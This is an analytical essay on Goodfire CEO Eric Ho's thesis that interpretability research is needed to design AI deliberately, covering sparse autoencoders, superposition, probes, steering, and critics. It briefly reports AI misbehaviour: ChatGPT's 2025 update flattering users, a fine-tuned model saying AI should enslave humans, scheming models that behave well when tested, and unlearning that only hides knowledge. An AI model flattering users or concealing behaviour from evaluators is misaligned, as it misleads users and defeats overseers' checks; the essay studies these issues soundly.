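# Eric Ho's thesis that interpretability is the foundation for intentionally designed AI

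## What Eric Ho claims, and the terms needed to follow him

Eric Ho is co-founder and chief executive of Goodfire, a San Francisco company that works on interpretability, the study of how a neural network processes information internally and why it gives the outputs it does. Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and scientific models such as those that predict the next letter in a strand of DNA. Engineers choose a network's structure and data, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network until its outputs look right, so nobody writes out its behaviour line by line. Ho argues that this leaves companies depending on systems that nobody can explain or repair, and that interpretability is the solution.

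Ho came to interpretability from recruitment software. According to Contrary Research, he founded Goodfire with Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath in June 2024. Ho and Balsam had worked together at RippleMatch, a company that uses AI in hiring. McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, had founded DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, as Deng noted in *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (2024). By November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* listed Goodfire among four outside groups evaluating OpenAI's models and safeguards.

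### The thesis and its three parts

Ho summarized his thesis in Sequoia Capital's July 2025 podcast interview *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*. He said that neural networks are taking on work where failure has serious consequences, and that to build them safely it will be "critical to be able to understand, edit and debug AI models". He argued that people who understand a model's inner workings can then "intentionally design it rather than just kind of grow it from data".

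The verbs "understand", "debug" and "edit" come from software engineering. Understanding a model here means knowing which internal parts produced an answer. Debugging it means tracing a bad behaviour back to the part of the network, and the training data, that caused it. Editing it means changing that part and leaving the rest alone. Ho's standard example is the ChatGPT update of April 2025, which made the chatbot flatter its users excessively. In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, an essay he signed that July, he points out that OpenAI's expert testers had sensed before release that something was "off". They had no tool for tracing that impression to a cause. Ho thinks they might have found one with good debugging tools.

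Three claims sit inside the thesis, and they can come apart:

1. Neural networks can be understood.
2. Designing a network deliberately requires that understanding.
3. The tools that customers will pay for are also the tools that make AI safe.

Ho has made both a modest and a bold version of the claim that networks can be understood. In the essay, he writes that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people will eventually be able to explain. In the interview, asked when researchers would confidently understand a network, he answered that "in 2028 we're gonna figure it all out", and invited his hosts to hold him to it. Much of Goodfire's programme needs only the modest version. McGrath, in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026), expects useful progress without a complete account of any model, because broad traits such as caution or verbosity are already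 fairly easy to detect.

Ho contrasts white-box methods, which use a model's internal values, with black-box methods, which use only its inputs, outputs and training data. Prompting and fine-tuning (the further training of a finished model on extra examples) are both black-box methods. He told Sequoia Capital that one can get "really, really far" with them. The success of today's chatbots therefore does not refute his claim about design, but precise and predictable control over behaviour, obtained from data and prompts alone, would count against it.

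Ho promises that the same tools will serve both customers and safety by making systems more useful, more reliable and better aligned with what people want. This could fail even if he is right about everything else, because customers pay to remove faults they have noticed, and the faults that worry safety researchers most are those a model might hide.

### Which words are Ho's

Goodfire's staff share a vocabulary, and it is easy to credit Ho with sentences that someone else wrote.

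The argument appears in an early form in Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, which Ho signed in November 2024. Developers cannot edit or debug a trained model in any meaningful way, he wrote, and this is "a terrible way to build software". His remedy at the time was steering, a method of adjusting a model while it runs, and he addressed it to programmers tired of rewriting their prompts. Safety came up only briefly, near the end. (Goodfire has since retired the interface that the post advertised.)

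Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* followed in April 2025. Goodfire's blog index credits the announcement to Ho, but the text quotes him as it quotes the investors, so only the quotations can safely be attributed to him. In them, Ho adds that nobody knows how to fix AI models because nobody understands the mechanisms by which they fail. He also links safety to commercial strength by calling the technology critical for models that are both "safe and powerful".

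Ho makes most of his case in two texts from July 2025, an interview with Sequoia and an essay. The interview added the contrast between growing a model and designing it, along with the 2028 date. Ho compared current training to letting a tree grow wild, and the approach he wants to bonsai, in which a gardener shapes the growth, though he said nobody would prune every weight by hand. The essay, dated 17 July, is his fullest statement. It extends the case from repairing models to auditing them and extracting scientific knowledge from them. It also proposes "model diffing", which compares the internals of two versions of a model to find out what a round of training changed. Ho thanks McGrath, Balsam and their colleague Myra Deng for key insights, and Michael Byun for help with the drafting.

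Goodfire published two texts on 5 February 2026. *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announces its Series B funding, has no named author. It contains the strongest wording about trust: partners and customers want to be able to design, edit and debug models "before we can trust them to do important work". Ho's only words in it are a pull quote, which describes interpretability as the toolset for learning to "design intelligence rather than stumbling into it". The other text, McGrath's essay, defines "intentional design" more narrowly than Ho did in 2025. Ho used the phrase for any deliberate engineering of a model's internal mechanisms, while McGrath means using interpretability during training to control what the model learns from each piece of data. Evidence that McGrath's method works would therefore support only part of what Ho has in mind.

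Ho has also made the case in other interviews, including one with MIT Technology Review in April 2026 and one with the podcast The Neuron, where he talked about curved structures inside models as well as the simpler ones described below.

### Weights, activations, features and circuits

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, arranged in layers. Its weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay fixed while people use the model. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights. One that Goodfire has studied, the Chinese company DeepSeek's language model R1, has 671 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights. Activations are the numbers that the network computes as it processes an input, so they change with the input. A neuron is a single unit that produces one activation.

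Anyone who has a copy of the model can read all of these values exactly. Ho emphasizes this because neuroscientists struggle to get any signal at all from a living brain. But the values come with no explanation of what they represent.

A layer's activations can be treated as a point in space. Just as two numbers mark a point on a sheet of paper, several thousand numbers mark a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. A feature is a pattern in the activations, usually a direction in that space, that represents one concept. The further the point lies along the direction for "dragon", the more strongly that concept is present. A circuit is a group of features that feed into one another to compute something. In Ho's example, which comes from early work on image recognition by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others at OpenAI, detectors for car windows, car bodies and wheels combine into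 a detector for cars.

Language models represent some things along curves rather than straight lines. Ho's essay cites a finding that they place numbers along a helix, which lets them add by rotating. McGrath concedes that describing or using such curved structures still takes researchers a great deal of effort.

### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Interpretability would be laborious but mostly straightforward if each neuron stood for one concept, but early researchers found neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous reacted to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A flat sheet has room for only two directions at right angles to each other, and a thousand-dimensional space has room for only a thousand. But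 that space can hold vastly more directions that are *almost* at right angles, and concepts stored along them interfere with one another only slightly. As a result, a single neuron takes part in many concepts at once.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing this. It is a second network, which Ho calls an "interpreter model", and researchers train it on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation x as a sum:

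x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is a feature direction, which the SAE learns once and keeps. Each aᵢ is a number, zero or greater, that gives the strength of feature i on the present input. The list of features is usually much longer than the list of numbers in x. Training pulls in two directions: the sum should come close to x, and nearly all the aᵢ should be zero. A common recipe is to minimise

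(squared distance between x and the sum) + λ × (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

where λ sets the price of using features. The directions all have length 1, since otherwise the SAE could dodge the price by stretching the directions and shrinking the strengths.

For example, suppose a layer has just two activations and the SAE has learned three directions, "French" at (1, 0), "cooking" at (0, 1) and "restaurant" at (0.6, 0.8). Three concepts share two dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. A sentence about a bistro produces x = (1.2, 1.7). The SAE can reproduce x perfectly with 1.2 of "French" plus 1.7 of "cooking", or it can use 2 of "restaurant" alone, which gives (1.2, 1.6) and misses by 0.1. With λ at 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 2.9 = 0.29 for the two-feature version and 0.01 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.21 for the one-feature version. Training minimizes the loss, so it pushes the SAE toward the single feature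 despite the small error.

That preference is an assumption about how networks work. In the example, researchers cannot tell from the arithmetic whether the model treats "restaurant" as a unit or combines "French" with "cooking". Ho proposes to measure progress by the share of a network that researchers can reconstruct, and then to increase that share. This measure is usable, but a good reconstruction does not prove that the model itself uses the features they found.

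Ho credits a group led by Lee Sharkey, then at Apollo Research and now at Goodfire, with pioneering SAEs for language models, and the AI company Anthropic with popularising them. The main appeal of SAEs is that nobody has to specify in advance which concepts to look for. In 2025 Ho said that the field had "mostly" resolved superposition, but added that the concepts were not yet clean and that editing with them did not work well.

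In October 2026 Cammarata, one of Ho's own researchers, challenged the premise in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that he and Olah had misread the original evidence. He now thinks the muddle in their early image model came mostly from flaws in its architecture and from weak tools, and that researchers can study neurons directly without first using a second network to untangle them. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reported that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes this. If Cammarata is right, Ho's claim that networks can be understood becomes easier to defend, but the tool Ho based much of it on in 2025 matters less.

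### How language models label features

An SAE finds feature directions but doesn't label them. There are thousands or millions, too many for people to label, so researchers use another language model. They show it passages on which a feature is strongly active and ask what the passages have in common. The answer becomes the feature's label. To test the label, they give a model only the label, ask it to predict where the feature will be active in new text, and compare the prediction with the real values.

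Cammarata started this line of work at OpenAI, studying single neurons, before he joined Goodfire. The early results were poor, and by his account the 2023 project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. Ho is confident because the method improves as language models do, so interpretability need not fall behind the systems it studies.

There is now some evidence for the improvement. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a Goodfire paper, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including McGrath and Cammarata, had AI agents run experiments on neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write descriptions of them. Given only a description, a judge model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is lenient, because a description that is far too broad ("sport" for a neuron about tennis serves) would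 still score well. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which damages the model's output, and then put back values guessed from the description. In the range where the neuron is strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that the method could have repaired at best. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would be difficult if they were wrong about what the neurons detect.

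### Probes, steering and editing

A probe is a small classifier, simpler than an SAE, that researchers train to detect a chosen property from a model's activations. Training requires labelled examples, such as statements that the model made up and statements that it did not, and the probe detects only the property it was trained on. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a number, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold.

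Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding some amount of a feature's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs. The weights do not change. Ho's 2024 post recommends steering over prompting because its strength is adjustable, but he admits that it cannot give a model knowledge it lacks. Steering can also have unwanted side effects. In the invented example, adding one unit of "restaurant" moves x from (1.2, 1.7) to (1.8, 2.5), which also increases "French" and "cooking" because the directions overlap. Side effects are well documented in real models too, though overlap may not be the cause. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) amplified features connected with refusing unsafe requests, which made the model harder to misuse but worsened its general abilities.

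Model editing goes further than steering by changing a model's trained weights or mechanisms to remove or alter one behaviour permanently. Ho's thesis depends on this ability more than any other. In July 2025, he told Sequoia Capital that Goodfire could steer a model in certain situations but had not "quite cracked" the surgical edit that produces a new model without unintended side effects.

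## Whether neural networks can be understood, and whether they need to be

Engineers cannot repair a mechanism they have not found, so the rest of Ho's programme depends on neural networks being understandable. He gives four reasons to think they are: researchers can observe and experiment on everything inside a network, they find structure there, their methods improve as computers and AI models do, and the field is young, with few people in it.

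### Complete access

In his July 2025 essay for Goodfire, Ho writes that whatever a network is doing is "fully observable if we just knew how to look". Researchers can change any value inside it and rerun the same input as often as their computing resources allow. Biologists have explained a great deal with indirect and imperfect measurements, so he expects networks to be easier. Christopher Potts of Stanford University makes the same comparison in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). Potts writes that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists don't seem daunted by their harder task.

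Complete access solves the problem of measurement, but neuroscience had other problems too. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had tested so many small regions that a few matched by chance, and the usual analysis did not correct for this. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same weakness. They point to cases in which SAEs, probes and even causal experiments gave plausible explanations of networks that had learned nothing, because their weights were still random.

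Ho's premise does suggest a solution. Experiments on networks are inexpensive, so a researcher can run the same analysis on a trained network and a random one, and discard any finding that appears in both. Méloux and colleagues want tests of this kind, in which each finding has to outperform an explicit alternative. They also raise the harder problem of identifiability. Two explanations may fit the same data equally well, and then collecting more data of the same kind will not settle which is right.

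### Structure inside the network

Ho's most concrete example of structure is Evo 2, Arc Institute's DNA model, which reads a sequence of nucleotides (the letters of DNA) and predicts the next one. Goodfire trained SAEs on its activations. Ho told Sequoia Capital that the team first matched features to things biologists had already annotated, such as transfer RNAs and the starts of coding sequences. The team also recovered each species' place on the tree of life from the activations. Ho takes this as a hint that models learn "natural ontologies", categories that exist independently of how people describe the world.

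Researchers can check these findings against what biologists already know, but most findings about chatbots have no such independent check. Still, the tree is less surprising than it sounds, because related species have similar DNA, and a network that tracked only the similarity of its inputs would also put species in roughly the right places. To show that Evo 2 uses the tree, researchers would need to alter that part of the activations and see the model's predictions change accordingly. They could also check only the features that matched known biology. Ho acknowledged that the others might represent undiscovered biology or might only be steps in the model's calculations.

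The helix on which language models place numbers is better evidence in one respect, because researchers also identified what the model uses it for, which is addition. But addition is a very small part of what a language model does. Ho also told Sequoia about universality, the broader idea that different networks develop similar circuits, and that image models develop some that resemble those in the brain's visual cortex. If that is right, work on one network would carry over to others.

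These examples leave open how much of a network has structure that people can read. SAEs once did badly by Ho's own measure, the share of a network that researchers can reconstruct. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when researchers replace the activations at one layer with an SAE's version, the model predicts text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit requires doing this at several layers at once, which may do further damage. Bushnaq thought that many people had missed the problem because researchers reported the loss (a measure of prediction error) on a linear scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, since the last improvements in a model take the most computing power. Ho's essay cites Bushnaq's later work on splitting a network's weights into components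 as one of the promising new techniques.

### Scale and youth

In machine learning, methods that learn structure from the data and improve with more computing power have tended to outperform others. Ho thinks interpretability will follow the same pattern. By mid-2025 Goodfire had scaled SAEs from toy models to DeepSeek's R1, and he expected automatic labelling to keep pace.

The models being studied keep growing too. Roelof Botha, one of Sequoia's interviewers, suggested that this made the work a labour of Sisyphus, and Ho agreed "in some ways". Potts reports a harsher objection from sceptics, that faithful explanations must become more complex as systems do, until nobody can use them. He answers that researchers should look for better kinds of explanation, which encourages them more than it rebuts the objection.

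*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep active on each token to stop its loss from rising more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold, from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The number also rose in the three other families of conventional models, though only 1.4-fold in one of them. AI agents may well be able to describe some 286,000 neurons, but people would then have to decide whether to trust the agents' account.

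The fourth reason is the weakest. Ho guessed in 2025 that fewer than 150 people in the world worked on interpretability full time, and he noted that computer vision and language processing went from academic curiosities to major technologies within a few years of being scaled up. Potts similarly lists number theory and information theory among subjects that people once thought useless. Both chose their examples from fields that succeeded. Being small and young is a good reason to excuse a field's thin results and to fund it more, but it isn't evidence that the results will come.

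### The 2028 prediction

During the quick-fire questions at the end of the Sequoia interview, Sonya Huang, the other host, asked Ho whether people would ever confidently understand a network's features, circuits and weights, and in what year. He said yes, in 2028, though perhaps not in those terms, since the field might need "a reconceptualization" of the units in which a network computes. In his essay the same month, he called the timeline uncertain and wrote that "success is not guaranteed".

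The essay is a better guide to Ho's considered view than the date he predicted. He had outside researchers comment on drafts of the essay, whereas he gave the date when asked for predictions. The prediction is also hard to score, because he did not say which network people would have to explain, or how much of it. And if the field does need a new idea of what a network's basic units are, nobody can know when that idea will arrive.

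Timing still matters to Ho's argument. He agrees with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that there is "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". If full understanding came some years after superintelligent systems were in wide use, it would be too late for his purpose.

### Cammarata's reinterpretation

Ho had called superposition mostly resolved, but fifteen months later Cammarata, one of his researchers, argued that there had been no superposition in the network that made the idea famous.

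That network is InceptionV1, an image-recognition model. When Cammarata and Olah first studied it, they could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata has now retrained it with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. He kept the size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. This experiment is the most informative, because the two theories predict different results. The superposition hypothesis predicts that a network too small to give each concept its own neuron will represent unrelated concepts in the same neuron. Cammarata's small networks instead had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car.

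Cammarata also re-examined the old examples. The circuit that introduced superposition seemed to show a car feature spread across dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there to retrieve later, but he reports that nothing later in the network retrieves it. He says the famous neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's coverage. He attributes most of the remaining confusion to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one pattern and expands to cover neighbouring ones. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy", so a researcher who saw only the finished neuron might well call these patterns unrelated.

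His figures for modern language models are more tentative. He counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as a single thing. He kept a number in the essay because early readers felt lost without one.

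Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire ran a further test on the Qwen model whose neurons they had described, a "mixture of experts" that sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons. At each step they switched off the least active 92.2% of neurons in the chosen blocks, and the loss rose by 2.9%. inneratom-ai objects that they left one block that runs on every token untouched, and that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons when this block is counted. Choosing the strongest neurons from the whole model lowers that to 12%. Bushnaq's warning about loss also applies here, since a rise of 2.9% may correspond to a good deal of lost training. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

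Support has also come from outside the company. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what makes neurons fire and what neurons contribute to a model's output. They worked in a fellows programme at Anthropic, an investor in Goodfire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so facts are spread out but still readable.

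Superposition may still occur in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it there because the pressure to compress is much greater than among the neurons, where she thinks overlapping concepts would cause too much interference. If she is right, Cammarata can be correct about neurons and SAEs can still be useful on the residual stream, although Bushnaq found them inadequate there.

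### The critics

Cammarata's essay drew extravagant praise, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in his work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Specialists were less enthusiastic, and Newsroom America's summary gives three of their replies. Potts called the post little more than a hunch and said it made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but thought it did little to change the big picture of interpretability.

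Potts's complaint has lost some of its force because he made it before the November papers came out, but Hilton's has not. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% don't conflict, because they measure different things. Cammarata counts the neurons whose job somebody can name, while Hilton is asking how much of the model's workings anybody can explain. Naming neurons does not explain how hundreds of thousands of them together produce a lie or a piece of flattery, and Cammarata himself says that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question. Cammarata also reports similar results in open models with trillions of parameters. But testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that nobody knows whether Goodfire's techniques apply to models with unpublished architectures, such as those of the leading companies, though the writer expects at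 least some of the work to transfer.

The evidence that people can understand a network's individual parts has grown stronger since July 2025. But if Cammarata is right, much of the field spent about six years building on a mistake made in 2019, which is a reason to distrust confidently predicted dates.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, had already lowered its ambitions. In March 2025 it reported that SAEs did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and it cut back its work on them. That December it argued for a "pragmatic" interpretability, in which researchers pick a concrete safety problem, try the simplest method first, and judge themselves by progress on the problem instead of by how much of the network they can reverse-engineer. This casts doubt on Ho's goal as well as his tools, because full understanding may be unnecessary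 if simple methods are enough.

### Does design require looking inside?

Ho told Sequoia Capital that he doubts anyone can truly design AI intentionally without white-box techniques. On its "about" page, his company, Goodfire, makes the milder claim that treating models as black boxes is "an unnecessary handicap", which would make design harder but not impossible. Ho's evidence mostly supports the modest claim that looking inside a model adds useful information, which hardly anyone disputes, rather than the stronger claim that deliberate design requires it.

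Discussing ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, Ho argues that OpenAI's black-box tests gave it little idea of what it was changing inside the model, and that the problem became clear only when users reported it. OpenAI then fixed it, and Potts notes that, as far as the public knows, interpretability played no part. People noticed the flattery in the model's behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and corrected them through further training and a better system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation). Potts, who wants interpretability to succeed, called this a missed chance for it. Ho's own explanation on the podcast didn't involve the model's internals either. He said that users like flattery and that training on their preferences rewards it. With better tools, OpenAI might have caught the problem before release, as Ho says, but it might also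 have done so by taking the testers' unease more seriously.

The emergent misalignment experiment by Owain Evans's research group supports Ho's argument more strongly. The group fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the assistant did not mention to the user. The resulting model gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original model never did. Ho thinks that fine-tuning strengthens whichever circuits produce the examples, and that these circuits were linked to other bad behaviour. Few people would have predicted the result from the training data, which counts against designing models by data alone.

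Yet the group discovered the effect, and learned something about its cause, with black-box methods, without examining the model's internals. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the effect disappeared. The code was just as insecure, so the effect apparently depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. That finding is useful to anyone choosing training data.

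Ho's analogies support the same conclusion. He compares black-box testing to a clinical trial, which shows how people respond to a drug, and interpretability to the biochemistry that shows why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it acts. Biochemistry helps chemists find new drugs and anticipate dangerous interactions, but a company that understands very well how its drug works still has to run the trial.

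The steam engine is a better analogy, and Ho tells it fairly. Engineers built bigger boilers at higher pressures without knowing the limits, and some exploded. Engines became safer and more reliable once thermodynamics explained them. Ho grants that the steam engine had already started the Industrial Revolution by then. He could have added that James Watt made his great improvement, a separate chamber for condensing the steam, in the 1760s, more than half a century before Sadi Carnot founded thermodynamics by studying engines like Watt's. Watt understood a good deal about heat and experimented carefully, but he did not have the theory. His case suggests that people can design deliberately with partial understanding, and that the full theory may come afterwards.

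Asked whether interpretability could help remove nationalist bias from foreign models, Ho said it could, but added that it is "relatively easy" to remove much of the propaganda from a DeepSeek model with ordinary tuning or more training data. This is the most damaging concession for his thesis because it describes intentional design by black-box methods, where a developer decides on a change in behaviour and largely gets it.

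The developer gets no assurance about the rest. A model that has stopped repeating propaganda in tests may have lost the tendency or may only have learned when to suppress it. "Unlearning", the attempt to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, has a similar problem. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it, and that examining neurons helped show how.

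The argument that interpretability is necessary is therefore stronger for checking a model than for designing one. Ho's essay lists scheming among the faults that are difficult to monitor without white-box methods, and a scheming model by definition behaves well when it expects a test. Potts said that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects those tests to start failing as the stakes rise and the situations become more adversarial.

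## From understanding a model to shaping it deliberately

Intentional design means using interpretability to decide what a model learns and how it behaves. In his 2025 essay for Goodfire, Ho compares it to bonsai, and ordinary training to letting a tree grow wild. He writes that wild trees bear incredible fruit, but branches break, and some trees grow diseased or gangly.

When Roelof Botha interviewed Ho for Sequoia Capital, he compared shaping a model to getting a body fit with the DNA it has, and editing a model to altering that DNA. He asked whether Goodfire would do both. Ho said yes, and added that nobody yet knew whether changing the weights directly or some other "shaping function" would work best.

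### Four things the phrase can mean

Steering a running model is the easiest kind of intentional design to demonstrate. Goodfire's 2025 demonstration, Paint with Ember, let people paint a concept such as "dragon wings" onto part of a canvas, and an image model drew it there. But the right steering strength is hard to find. In *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief technology officer Dan Balsam discusses an older Ember demonstration in which weak steering did nothing and strong steering produced gibberish. He attributes this to the geometry of the model's internal representations. Models arrange the days of the week in a circle, so a straight push from Monday towards Friday passes through the middle of the circle, which doesn't correspond to any day. Goodfire gets better control by steering along the curve.

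Editing a trained model is harder, and Ho admitted in July 2025 that Goodfire could not yet do it without side effects. According to the host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire later identified which weights a model uses to memorize facts and which it uses for general reasoning, and removing the memorization weights improved performance on some reasoning tasks. Removing a whole ability is coarser than the editing Ho wants, which would remove single behaviours.

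Developers can also choose the training data. During later training, OLMo 2 7B, an open model, began complying with certain harmful requests it had previously refused. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* used probes to find the training examples responsible. Removing them and retraining the model significantly reduced the behaviour.

The fourth meaning is McGrath's narrower one, controlling what a model learns from its training data. In his essay for Goodfire, he compares ordinary training to selective breeding and intentional design to genetic engineering. Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again. McGrath wants to correct what the model is learning during training.

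### Splitting up a lesson

When a model trains on a text, a procedure called backpropagation works backwards from the model's error to calculate how a small change in each weight, or adjustable internal number, would affect that error. Gradient descent then uses these results, called the gradient, to shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

McGrath's example is a text in which someone does simple arithmetic while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also learns to talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, he takes the features that an SAE has found and scores each one in three steps:

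1. At each token, take the inner product of the feature's direction with the gradient (multiply the matching numbers and add up the results).
2. Multiply this by the feature's activation at that token.
3. Average over the text.

In symbols, for a text of T tokens:

scoreᵢ = (1/T) × Σₜ aᵢ(t) × (dᵢ · g(t))

Here dᵢ is the feature's direction, aᵢ(t) is its activation at token t, and g(t) is the negative gradient at that token, so that a positive score means training strengthens the feature.

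Suppose the text contains "7 plus 5 be 12". After "5", the model has to predict "be", where most writers would put "is", so the push is mainly towards pirate speech, with g = (0.1, 0.6). After "be", it has to predict "12", so the push is mainly towards arithmetic, with g = (0.8, 0.1). Both values of g are invented.

| Feature and direction | At "5" | At "be" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (1, 0) | 0.1 × activation of 1 = 0.1 | 0.8 × activation of 3 = 2.4 | 1.25 |
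| Pirate speech (0, 1) | 0.6 × activation of 2 = 1.2 | 0.1 × activation of 1 = 0.1 | 0.65 |

Both scores are positive, so the text teaches both, but it teaches arithmetic about twice as strongly. McGrath's real example also strengthened features for encouraging language and for phrases beginning with "So", which nobody had intended to teach. He calls the method "somewhat hacky", and it has at least one limitation. A feature that is inactive throughout the text scores zero, even if training will make it important.

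Feature labels let people give feedback in words. If a user complains about the pirate talk, a language model can look through the list and mark the features to leave out. McGrath imagines a model doing this for every training example, guided by a written constitution.

He concedes that ordinary methods could solve the pirate problem. A developer could generate arithmetic solutions in plain English, or pair pirate and plain answers and train the model to prefer the plain ones. His method would need no extra data, but it would be most useful for unwanted lessons that nobody had thought to write counterexamples for.

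### Why deleting the pirate direction fails

The obvious way to leave out a lesson, deleting its direction from the gradient, does not work. In the example, the deletion sets the second number to zero, so (0.1, 0.6) becomes (0.1, 0). The text still has "be" where the model expected "is", so the error remains, and each new pirate text produces the same push. Many parts of a network can contribute to pirate speech, and the layers after the deletion learn it instead because they still receive the full correction. McGrath calls this fighting backprop, and on The Cognitive Revolution he said that gradient descent "will always win".

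"Not fighting backprop" means changing the training so that the error no longer pushes the model towards the unwanted lesson. McGrath's favourite illustration is inoculation prompting, which other researchers developed. In the pirate example, this would mean adding an instruction to talk like a pirate during training and dropping it afterwards. With that instruction, the model already predicts "be", so it has little left to learn about pirates but still has to learn the arithmetic. In preventative steering, which works similarly, researchers add the unwanted direction to the model's activations during training and remove it afterwards.

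Inoculation prompting, the clearest example of McGrath's principle, is a black-box method that needs no interpretability. McGrath responds that a fixed prompt applies to every training example, relevant or not, whereas someone who can see what the model learns from each one could intervene only where necessary.

McGrath writes that "there are algorithms that allow" developers to select from the list of lessons, but his essay does not give the selection algorithm in full. It names four techniques that inspired Goodfire's work, including preventative steering and gradient routing. On the podcast he said he was being "cagey" because of commercial interest and because nobody can take back a published technique if it turns out to be dangerous. Both reasons are reasonable, but outsiders can't yet test the selection step, which his version of intentional design depends on.

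### Using a probe as the reward

Goodfire's most fully documented result comes from a simpler idea. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT to make up fewer facts. Their method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), reinforces behavior that a probe of the model's internals scores highly. Ordinary reinforcement learning works well for mathematics and code, where a computer can check answers quickly, but checking a long biography requires looking up every claim.

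The team, which included McGrath, gave Gemma about 20,000 questions from Longfact++, a dataset designed to elicit long factual answers. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out nearly five million claims and checked them by web search. About 23% were unsupported. The team used these results to train two probes that detect doubtful claims from Gemma's activations. When the probes flag a claim, Gemma must maintain, correct or retract it. Two more probes, trained on Gemini's grades of earlier attempts, score corrections and retractions. The reward is that score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance.

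Hallucinations fell by 58%, but only 10 points of that came from the retrained model making fewer errors on its own. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections as Gemma wrote, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The full system also generated 32 candidate corrections each time and kept the best. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning, Gemma's hallucinations fell by roughly 31%, more than half of the full system's reduction.

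Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064. The labels for the probes are an additional one-time cost. The team also had the original Gemma rate its own corrections from 1 to 10. The probes beat these ratings by nearly 15 percentage points when choosing among 256 attempts. This is good evidence for looking inside the model, because Gemma's activations contained information about quality that its written judgments did not.

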